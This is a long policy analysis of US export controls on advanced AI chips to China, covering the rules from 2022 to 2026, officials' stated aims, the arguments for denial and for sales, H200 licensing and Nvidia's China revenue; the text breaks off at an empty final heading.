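# Do AI Chip Export Controls on China Achieve Their Aims?

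## What the controls restrict and what they were meant to achieve

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which work mainly through licences. A company must apply to BIS for a licence before it ships a listed product to China, and for the most advanced products BIS starts from a "presumption of denial". Many goods that foreign companies make with American technology need a licence too, so a chip factory in Taiwan has to follow the rules when it takes orders from Chinese designers. The Biden administration began the controls, and the second Trump administration has kept them but made large changes. Officials have justified the controls in several ways over four years,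 and people who disagree about whether they work are often judging them against different aims.

### Why AI needs special chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions, and a computer that trains or runs the model spends most of its time multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that Nvidia and its rivals first sold for video games, does thousands at once. GPUs and similar chips now do nearly all the heavy computation in AI, and the computing power they supply is usually called "compute". Training, the process by which a model learns from data, requires the largest concentrations of compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train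 GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do work, needs fewer chips per task but continues for as long as people use the model.

A chip's logic circuits do the arithmetic, but they sit idle when data arrive late, so AI chipmakers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters most in inference, when a trained model produces answers, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for roughly every word. Fast links between chips also matter, because training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, takes thousands of chips, and slow links leave them idle until results arrive from the others.

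BIS at first restricted chips that had both powerful logic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links, and in 2023 BIS dropped link speed from its criteria. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much weaker logic but fast memory, and the government restricted it in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported in a securities filing that the new licence requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed, or a combination of the two.

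Raw chip counts are misleading because chips differ so much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the on-paper processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The analyst Richard Windsor, cited by Mobile World Live, put the H20's computing throughput at 14% of an H100's. China reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips legally in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). If all of them were H20s, they would total 1,000,000 × 0.14 = 140,000 H100e. That figure understates their usefulness for inference, because H100e measures only processing power and an H20 reads from its memory faster than an H100 does.

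BIS uses a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

### Process nodes and EUV lithography

A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technique a process node and name it by a length in nanometres (nm), such as 14 nm or 7 nm. The names no longer correspond to any one dimension of the chip, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors, more of them in the same area, and less energy for each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule, says nodes matter because smaller dimensions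 bring faster operation, more data storage and greater computational efficiency.

To print the finest patterns in one pass, a fab needs light of a very short wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines provide it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs over $100 million. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, has EUV machines, but SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has never received one from ASML. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure.

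SMIC works instead with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength more than ten times that of EUV. A DUV machine can still produce fine patterns through multi-patterning, in which the fab splits each pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the silicon several times. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7 nm processor from SMIC, although BIS had set its threshold at 16/14 nm. TSMC had made its own early 7 nm chips the same way, but it has since moved on to EUV and to smaller nodes. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and the risk of defects. Chinese fabs can therefore still reach smaller nodes without EUV, but every advanced chip is more expensive for them and harder to produce in volume.

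### The rules in order

- October 7, 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, for goods bound for supercomputers in China, and for equipment bound for Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists these thresholds alongside others for memory chips.
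- October 17, 2023: BIS changed its definition of a restricted chip, added more equipment, and extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) has the details.
- December 2, 2024: BIS restricted HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.
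- April to July 2025: On April 9 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts, it backtracked and promised the licences.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, for a fee to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed out of the deal, Fortune (2025) reported. BIS put the decision into regulation on January 15, 2026.
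- November 19, 2026: An interim final rule, one that takes effect while the agency still collects comments, came into force. Under it, exporters need a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

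BIS also used the November rule to formally withdraw most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts", though the H200 decision ran against it. The ban on the most advanced American chips still stood in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

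### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind the controls on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule. Washington had long followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) dropped that approach and said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." That statement does not mention AI models. Covington (2022) read the October rules as the policy he had previewed.

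Officials could check whether the United States was two generations ahead, the target under the sliding scale, but Sullivan's standard of a lead "as large as possible" does not define how large is enough. Under his standard, any Chinese advance counts as a shortfall, and even a wide gap could have been wider.

In the legal texts, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It stated in the October 2022 rule that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. When BIS tightened the rules a year later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the goal had not changed, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023).

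Although the stated aim was military, BIS restricted sales to the whole country, not only to the Chinese army, because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion". The policy lowers the barriers between civilian and defence industry, which BIS argued makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in weapons. If that argument is right, even a narrow military aim requires Washington to hold back China's civilian AI firms; otherwise, the controls reach much further than their stated purpose.

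The controls targeted Chinese chipmaking from the start, but officials later described that aim more broadly. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it meant to limit China's ability to make chips "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In December 2024 it named two "primary objectives", which were to slow China's development of advanced AI with the potential to change warfare and to impair China's development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second objective was not limited to chips for particular uses, though officials still justified it on military grounds.

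The Trump administration has applied a different standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on the H200, cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and attached conditions so that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. Staying ahead is a much easier target than staying as far ahead as possible. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, added a commercial aim in an agency release, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule more narrowly, as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

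### Four tests of success

After leaving office, Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. Officials' stated aims and their use of the controls support at least four definitions, and each requires different evidence.

Absolute slowdown means that China's AI or its chip industry is behind where it would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so any verdict depends on a hypothetical scenario. AI Frontiers published one in which SMIC buys EUV machines from 2019 on, the Chinese state gives it more funding, and it becomes the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. In that scenario, the controls slowed China a great deal. Someone who thinks that Beijing raised its spending because of the controls would assume lower spending without them and find a smaller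 slowdown, perhaps none.

Relative lead compares where the United States and China actually stand. It can be measured as a compute gap, the ratio of US compute to the compute that Chinese firms can use at home or abroad, or as a model gap, the time or test score by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. American investment widens the lead just as Chinese shortages do, so the lead could grow even if the controls had hardly slowed China. Harithas describes the controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is to build up compute in the United States and among its partners.

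The aim of keeping chips from China's military concerns a much smaller group of users. A few thousand chips would barely change the country's total, but they could be very useful to a weapons laboratory. Evidence on whether the controls achieve this aim has to come from procurement records and weapons programmes, and test scores of commercial models are of little help.

None of the rules lists bargaining value as an aim. The closest official statement is Sullivan's remark in 2022 that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. In practice, the controls have changed alongside trade talks. Built In links the H20 reversals to the tariff dispute. After the H200 announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) raised the question of how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi Jinping. As bargaining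 tools, the controls succeed if Washington gets something for loosening them or for holding back a new one. This test conflicts with the others, because a government can trade away a restriction only by giving up some of its effect.

Harithas's chip estimates support different verdicts depending on which aim is being judged. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The threefold American lead is wider in H100e because the American chips are better. Judged by relative lead, the controls look successful. But Harithas doubts that national totals matter much. He thinks it matters more whether China can gather enough chips for a single laboratory to match the leading American ones, and he judged that it could already equal the largest American training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 GPUs. The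 controls might therefore barely slow that laboratory, at least until a frontier model needs millions of chips, which he expects by 2030.

The same count can't be used to judge whether the controls keep chips from China's military, because it does not show who has them. About 2.7 million of the 4.6 million were chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. Washington could threaten to stop those sales as a bargaining tool, but they also supplied more than half of a stock that American officials wanted to keep small.

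An assessment that AI Frontiers published in July 2025 also found mixed results. Restrictions on equipment had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, and Chinese firms had built almost no AI infrastructure abroad, but Chinese models scored about as well as American ones on standard tests. The controls therefore looked like a success that summer if judged by chip production, but a failure if judged by the gap between Chinese and American models.

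Whether selling the H200 to China fits the aim of the controls depends on how large a lead they were meant to preserve. The sale would have satisfied the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned, because Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell, with Rubin to follow. By his later standard it was a step backwards because, as Bloomberg Government noted, the H200 was at least a generation ahead of China's best chips.

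The conflict between bargaining and denial became public in November 2026. ABC News reported that Trump had suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Lutnick put calm relations ahead of denying China chips. It is unclear how much any delay helped China get chips, since the Commerce and Justice departments said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025.

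## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of denial, which means withholding advanced chips and chipmaking tools to keep China's compute small, believe that compute is the only major ingredient of AI in which the United States is far ahead. Chris McGuire has made the most detailed version of this argument. He spent a decade at the State Department and, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, made a similar case to a Senate committee in June 2026 as a fellow of the Hudson Institute think tank. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wants tighter controls. Some of these advocates have a stake in the controls, since McGuire served in the administration that began them and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

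### From more chips to a growing lead

The argument starts with how much compute a frontier model needs. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), found that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a lab with just enough compute to train today's best model will need about 18 times as much in two years to train the best model then. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute. Because of that growth, Harithas at CSIS doesn't think the controls have to be a perfect embargo. He expects China's improvised clusters to fall short once a frontier model needs millions of chips.

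McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else that matters: data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. It is less clear whether Chinese labs have enough money. Dmitri Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, told a House committee that cash was not the constraint, and cited the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, who blamed the chip embargo rather than a lack of funding. Anthropic believes Chinese labs are short of capital as well as chips. If Anthropic is right, chip sales would narrow the gap less than McGuire fears, because the labs could not afford many chips. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026, so at least the largest seem to have the money.

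Chinese AI leaders complain about chips too. House testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) quotes several who spoke at a summit in Beijing that January. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and blamed the compute gap. Feith sees such complaints, along with the smuggling, as signs of "a policy that is biting". They are good evidence that Chinese labs want more chips than they can get, but weaker evidence that the shortage explains why those labs trail American ones, since American labs want more chips as well. McGuire himself notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand.

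Advocates expect the lead to grow, partly because Nvidia releases a stronger chip every year while the equipment controls have held China's SMIC at about 7 nm. McGuire used the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to calculate that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

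The other reason is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test ideas by running experiments, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and gives the same reply to people who say that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to be inventive. It accepts that they are, but thinks that efficient methods multiply the compute a lab has and cannot replace it. If a new method halves the compute needed for a result, a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival can still do ten times as much once both adopt it. The reply is weaker if the smaller lab can keep its methods secret, or if it can skip many of the experiments by copying the larger one.

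A chip shortage can also hurt a lab whose models are as good as American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but still treated total compute as a large American advantage because it affects how far AI can transform an economy. For example, after the Chinese lab Zhipu released a new model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers and it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number, according to an essay for the Asia Society.

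On this view, China should be denied the H200 even though Nvidia has since made better chips, because a Chinese company that wants to serve customers around the world needs many decent chips more than it needs a few of the best. Using H200s at home would also free Huawei's chips for data centres abroad, which would compete with American cloud companies.

### Why a lead of months might be decisive

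In May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. To show why a lead of that size could matter, it points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the lead time to break into American infrastructure.

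Some advocates go further and argue that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could make a short lead permanent. Labs already use models to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, describes this as not yet possible but perhaps near.

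Automating AI research could make a lead in AI more valuable. Suppose that American labs are six months ahead and that the capability of AI systems, on some measure, doubles every year. American systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones (2 to the power of 6/12). If automated research made capability double every month in both countries, the same six-month lead would make American systems 64 times as capable (2 to the power of 6). The lead could also lengthen, because the country that automates its research first speeds up first, and because more chips can run more automated researchers. Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, believes that the first country to reach this point will have "a compounding advantage that may never be closed".

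If that is right, denial does not have to work for very long. A delay of two or three years would be enough if AI began to improve itself within that time, even if China eventually learned to make its own chips, which is the usual objection. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and prevented distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues for limits on the speed of frontier development, which in Rhodium Group's account the United States could accept only if China slowed down as well.

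Nobody has yet seen a model build its successor unaided, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect self-improvement to be another step in the normal course of AI development. Even a very fast leader might not keep its lead if the follower could copy its work. Anthropic itself says Chinese labs have stayed close partly by distilling American models, and faster American progress would give them better models to distil. A decisive lead would therefore depend on American labs protecting their models as well as on Washington withholding chips.

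### McGuire's estimate for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. McGuire then estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

In McGuire's most generous scenario for Huawei, the company makes two million AI chips in 2026, each at most 80% as powerful on paper as an H200. That comes to at most 1.6 million H200s' worth of compute, about half of what the sale of three million H200s would add. McGuire also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the three million equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then in operation.

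Several of his assumptions favour China. He took high-end figures for Huawei's output, and he compared chips by their advertised performance, although DeepSeek's researchers had found that Huawei's best chip performed only 60% as well as an H100 in practice. Others may overstate the importance of the sales. He left out China's smaller chip designers, though he estimated that one of them, Cambricon, would add only about 12% to Huawei's total. He also counted only compute that China could acquire legally at home, which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

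The estimate depends most on the figure of three million chips. McGuire used that number as a scenario, along with another 4.5 million chips in 2027. It became unlikely in January 2026, when BIS capped sales of each chip to China at half of what the seller shipped to American customers. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire estimated that the cap would allow about one million H200s and perhaps another million of the older H100s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) estimated almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. Even one million H200s, McGuire calculated, would add 250% to the compute that China could install that year from its own production, which implies that its own chips would amount to only about 400,000 H200s.

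Actual deliveries were far smaller. According to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April 2026. On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), compared with 750,000 each in McGuire's scenario. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

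Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or about 3% of three million. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, who was also interim chief executive at the time, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report published by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

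None of this refutes McGuire's arithmetic, which was about what would happen if China got the chips. But it does mean that the decision he opposed had given China very little compute by late 2026. It also counts against another claim he made in December, that China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win better chips, because none arrived for months after Washington offered a much better one.

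Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to push Chinese labs towards Huawei, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better chips by other routes. The American licence conditions may have mattered too, since McGuire had predicted in January that they would block most or all exports if BIS applied them faithfully. An American ban would have added little if Beijing kept the H200s out, but if the licence conditions did, the United States was still denying China the chips after officially allowing the sales.

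### What the case needs to be true

The case for denial rests on three factual claims: that the controls reduce the compute Chinese firms can use, that a lack of compute holds back Chinese AI, and that China cannot soon make enough advanced chips of its own.

A ban on sales may not reduce Chinese firms' compute, because they can smuggle chips or rent them in other countries. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Advocates of the controls argue that this calls for stricter enforcement. Smuggling on this scale would also make Nvidia's legal sales a poor measure of how well the controls work.

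Even a large compute gap would matter less if Chinese labs could match American models with far fewer chips. Harithas expects China to look for algorithms that need less compute, which would make the controls less relevant. Evidence that Chinese models had kept up would weaken the claim that denial preserves a lead in capability, though China might still lack enough chips to run those models for everyone who wants to use them.

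The long-run effect of denying China chips may depend most on China's own chip production. Rhodium Group compared strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, with a more transactional policy under which Chinese firms would rent American chips through American cloud companies. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement leaves the compute gap at 17 to 1 in 2030, compared with 5 to 1 under the transactional policy. If production grows quickly, the gap under strict enforcement peaks at 12 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, compared with 3 to 1 under the transactional policy that year. Denial would then give the US a large advantage for a few years, rather than the growing lead its supporters expect.

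## The case for selling: Chinese dependence and American revenue

Supporters of selling chips to China agree that compute matters, but they would rather have Chinese labs depend on American chips than learn to do without them. They want to sell China good American chips, but not the best, so that it keeps buying them. Jensen Huang argued for this strategy for years as chief executive of Nvidia, until he resigned in November 2026 at the board's request. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the case from inside the administration. Nvidia stands to earn a great deal from the policy, much as Anthropic stands to gain from denying China the chips.

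In July 2025, when the administration promised to license the H20, Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Sacks, more worried about Huawei, argued that a ban would hand the company the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with an outdated chip. Huang called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise argues that denying China American chips will make it better at producing its own and so weaken American leadership in AI.

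### How sales would keep China dependent

Much of the argument depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. AI engineers rarely program a chip directly. Their code calls libraries of ready-made routines for common calculations, and Nvidia has spent almost two decades tuning its libraries to its own hardware. A lab that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace those routines with Huawei's, rewrite whatever its engineers tuned by hand, and find the new bugs. As more engineers learn CUDA and build tools on it, other labs have more reason to choose Nvidia.

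Nvidia thinks the effect reaches beyond China. It told investors in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that its exclusion from the Chinese market had helped competitors build "larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". It also warned that open models, which anyone can download and run, could reduce demand for its chips if developers run them on rival hardware. Many popular open models are Chinese. If their makers tune them for Huawei's chips first, customers in other countries might have a reason to buy those chips too.

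There is some evidence that Chinese labs can leave CUDA when they have to. Kumar and Sahu (2026) report in *From Chips to LLMs* that DeepSeek built its V4 model to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it on the day of its release. But DeepSeek seems to have used a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips for training. This is roughly what one would expect, since a finished model repeats the same operations and engineers can tune a new chip for it once, whereas researchers keep changing what they train. Chinese researchers may therefore depend on CUDA for longer than the companies that serve their models to the public.

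Critics of the strategy also doubt that selling a chip gives the seller much leverage over the buyer. CNAS (2025) argues that a chip, unlike electricity, is bought once and then runs whatever code its owner likes, whereas a power company keeps control of supply and price. Chinese firms can use Nvidia's CUDA software today and put their own software on the same hardware later. American labs have already reduced their reliance on Nvidia's software. Anthropic, for example, started on Nvidia's chips and now also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

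Washington could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips. This would hurt a lab that had planned to use them, because AI chips go out of date within a few years, but the lab would keep the chips it had already bought. Selling chips therefore gives Washington some leverage over China's future compute but increases the compute China has now, and this tradeoff looks worse the more the next few years matter.

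Advocates also expect sales to take customers from Huawei, leaving it with less revenue for research and fewer engineers reporting faults in its software. But Huawei loses a sale to Nvidia only if it had a chip to sell. Kumar and Sahu write that China still struggles to mass-produce its own AI chips, and that only about 20% of the chips from SMIC's 5 nm process are usable. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's revenue. Imports could still slow the development of Huawei's software, because engineers with a choice would spend their time on CUDA. They would reduce Huawei's revenue more once Chinese factories could make enough chips to meet demand.

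### The terms of the H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump went beyond allowing H20 sales and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. This was a much more generous offer than the one Lutnick had described five months earlier. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes the idea behind the sales as getting Chinese companies "hooked" on less powerful Nvidia chips so that they would not bother to develop their own.

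Besides capping sales at half of American volume, BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Sellers also had to check who their customers were, to keep the chips from military users. Kumar and Sahu put the number of approved Chinese buyers at ten, with a limit of 75,000 chips each, although other reports gave a limit of 100,000. At the lower limit, the ten buyers could have bought 750,000 chips in total.

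Washington collects its 25% share as a tariff on imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's licence, received in February 2026, requires the chips to pass through the US for inspection before they go to China, and the tariff is due when they enter the US. Some commentators still regard this as an illegal licence fee, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Officials had said they expected 15% or more of the revenue from H20 sales, but they never published a regulation requiring it.

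These terms work against the aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, which would be better served by selling them plenty of chips at a good price. The cap limits how many developers can get the chips, and the tariff either raises the price or comes out of Nvidia's margin. Nvidia warned investors that it might not be able to pass the cost on to its customers. The terms make more sense as a compromise with supporters of denial, who wanted China's total compute to stay small.

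The fee has not raised much money either. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government received about $600 million.

### If superintelligence is not imminent

The February 2026 Brookings commentary defended the H200 decision by arguing that AI was progressing slowly. It took up a question Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had asked in *Foreign Affairs* the month before, whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence (systems that far surpass people at every cognitive task) or plateau for a long time.

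Brookings accepted that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence was close and only the best American chips could produce it, but thought the evidence pointed to a plateau in AI progress. Adding data and compute seemed to have "hit a wall", benchmark scores were improving only modestly, and the leading models had become commodities that customers chose by price and ease of use. In that case, China would lose little by being somewhat behind, while American firms would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to increasingly capable Chinese competitors.

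AI capabilities did not plateau. By April Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn software flaws into attacks. Kumar and Sahu report that Washington has since ordered a halt to foreign access to the most advanced American model. That order would make little sense if the model were a commodity. By December Rhodium Group thought that full self-improvement by AI might be near.

The end of the plateau strengthens the case for denial by Brookings' own reasoning, because Brookings had argued that the value of a blockade depended on how fast AI was moving. But fast progress doesn't show that the controls work. Brookings also argued that DeepSeek and Alibaba had built highly capable models despite the controls, and that Zhipu had trained one entirely on Chinese chips. It weakened that objection in June, when it attributed the Chinese models' lag of several months to the compute shortage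 the controls had caused. That lag could be a much more serious handicap when progress is fast than when it is slow.

Another part of the argument is stronger. The June commentary suggests that Chinese officials care less about having the best model than about spreading good-enough models through the economy, where cheap electricity and low prices help. A factory may not need a frontier model to plan its maintenance. This is less reassuring about hacking or weapons research, where the best model may be able to do things the second-best cannot.

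Huang's case assumes only that nobody wins for good, so the competition remains a long commercial one in which having customers helps. It does not depend on a plateau in AI progress. Rhodium Group treats whether anyone can win for good as the central disagreement between the two camps. If Huang is right, years of influence over China's hardware justify allowing China a few months of progress, but if Anthropic is right, those months might decide the outcome.

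### What Nvidia and other chip companies lost

Nvidia's sales to China grew after the controls began, though they became a smaller part of its business. In fiscal 2022, which ended that January and was its last full year before them, it reported $7.1 billion from China, about 26% of its revenue. Later figures aren't directly comparable. During fiscal 2026 Nvidia began to count revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters instead of the place it shipped to, as TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. Nvidia's *Segment Information* applies the new method to three years:

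| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and count sales to Chinese server makers even if the servers end up in another country. They therefore overstate what Nvidia sold for use in Chinese data centres, but they do show when its revenue from Chinese customers changed. Nvidia doubled that revenue from fiscal 2024 to 2025 by selling chips it had weakened to meet the export rules. Brookings estimates that Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 from the H20 alone, one of these chips. Revenue dropped after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 too.

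If Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers had grown as fast in fiscal 2026 as its revenue from everyone else, that revenue would have reached about $47 billion. That is $27 billion more than it received from them, or an eighth of the company's total revenue. This is a high estimate of the loss, because it assumes that Chinese demand would have kept up with the American boom and that Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

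The direct cost of the H20 restriction was much smaller. Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and eventually took one of $4.5 billion, for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. Its operating profit that year was $130.4 billion. After Washington licensed the H20 again in August 2025, Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth. AMD, whose MI308 chip fell under the same restriction, took about $800 million in charges and expected to lose roughly $1.5 billion in sales in 2025.

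Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market vary more than its revenue does. Kumar and Sahu estimate that its share fell from over 95% to under 60%, while Brookings wrote in June 2026 that American companies had "exactly zero". The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods. Nvidia sold many H20s in early 2025 but had sold no H200s when Brookings wrote. Licensed sales picked up for a while in autumn 2026.

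At the companies that make chipmaking equipment, by contrast, China's share of revenue rose between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024. According to their annual reports, it went from 28% to 37% at Applied Materials, from 31% to 42% at Lam Research, from 29% to 43% at KLA and from 14% to 36% at the Dutch company ASML. The controls mainly covered machines for advanced chips, and Chinese factories bought large numbers of machines for older processes. They did so partly to stock up before the rules got tighter, so some of that revenue came from purchases they would otherwise have made later. By fiscal 2025 China's share had fallen to between 30% and 34% at the three American firms, still at or above its level before the controls.

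### Evidence from other American suppliers

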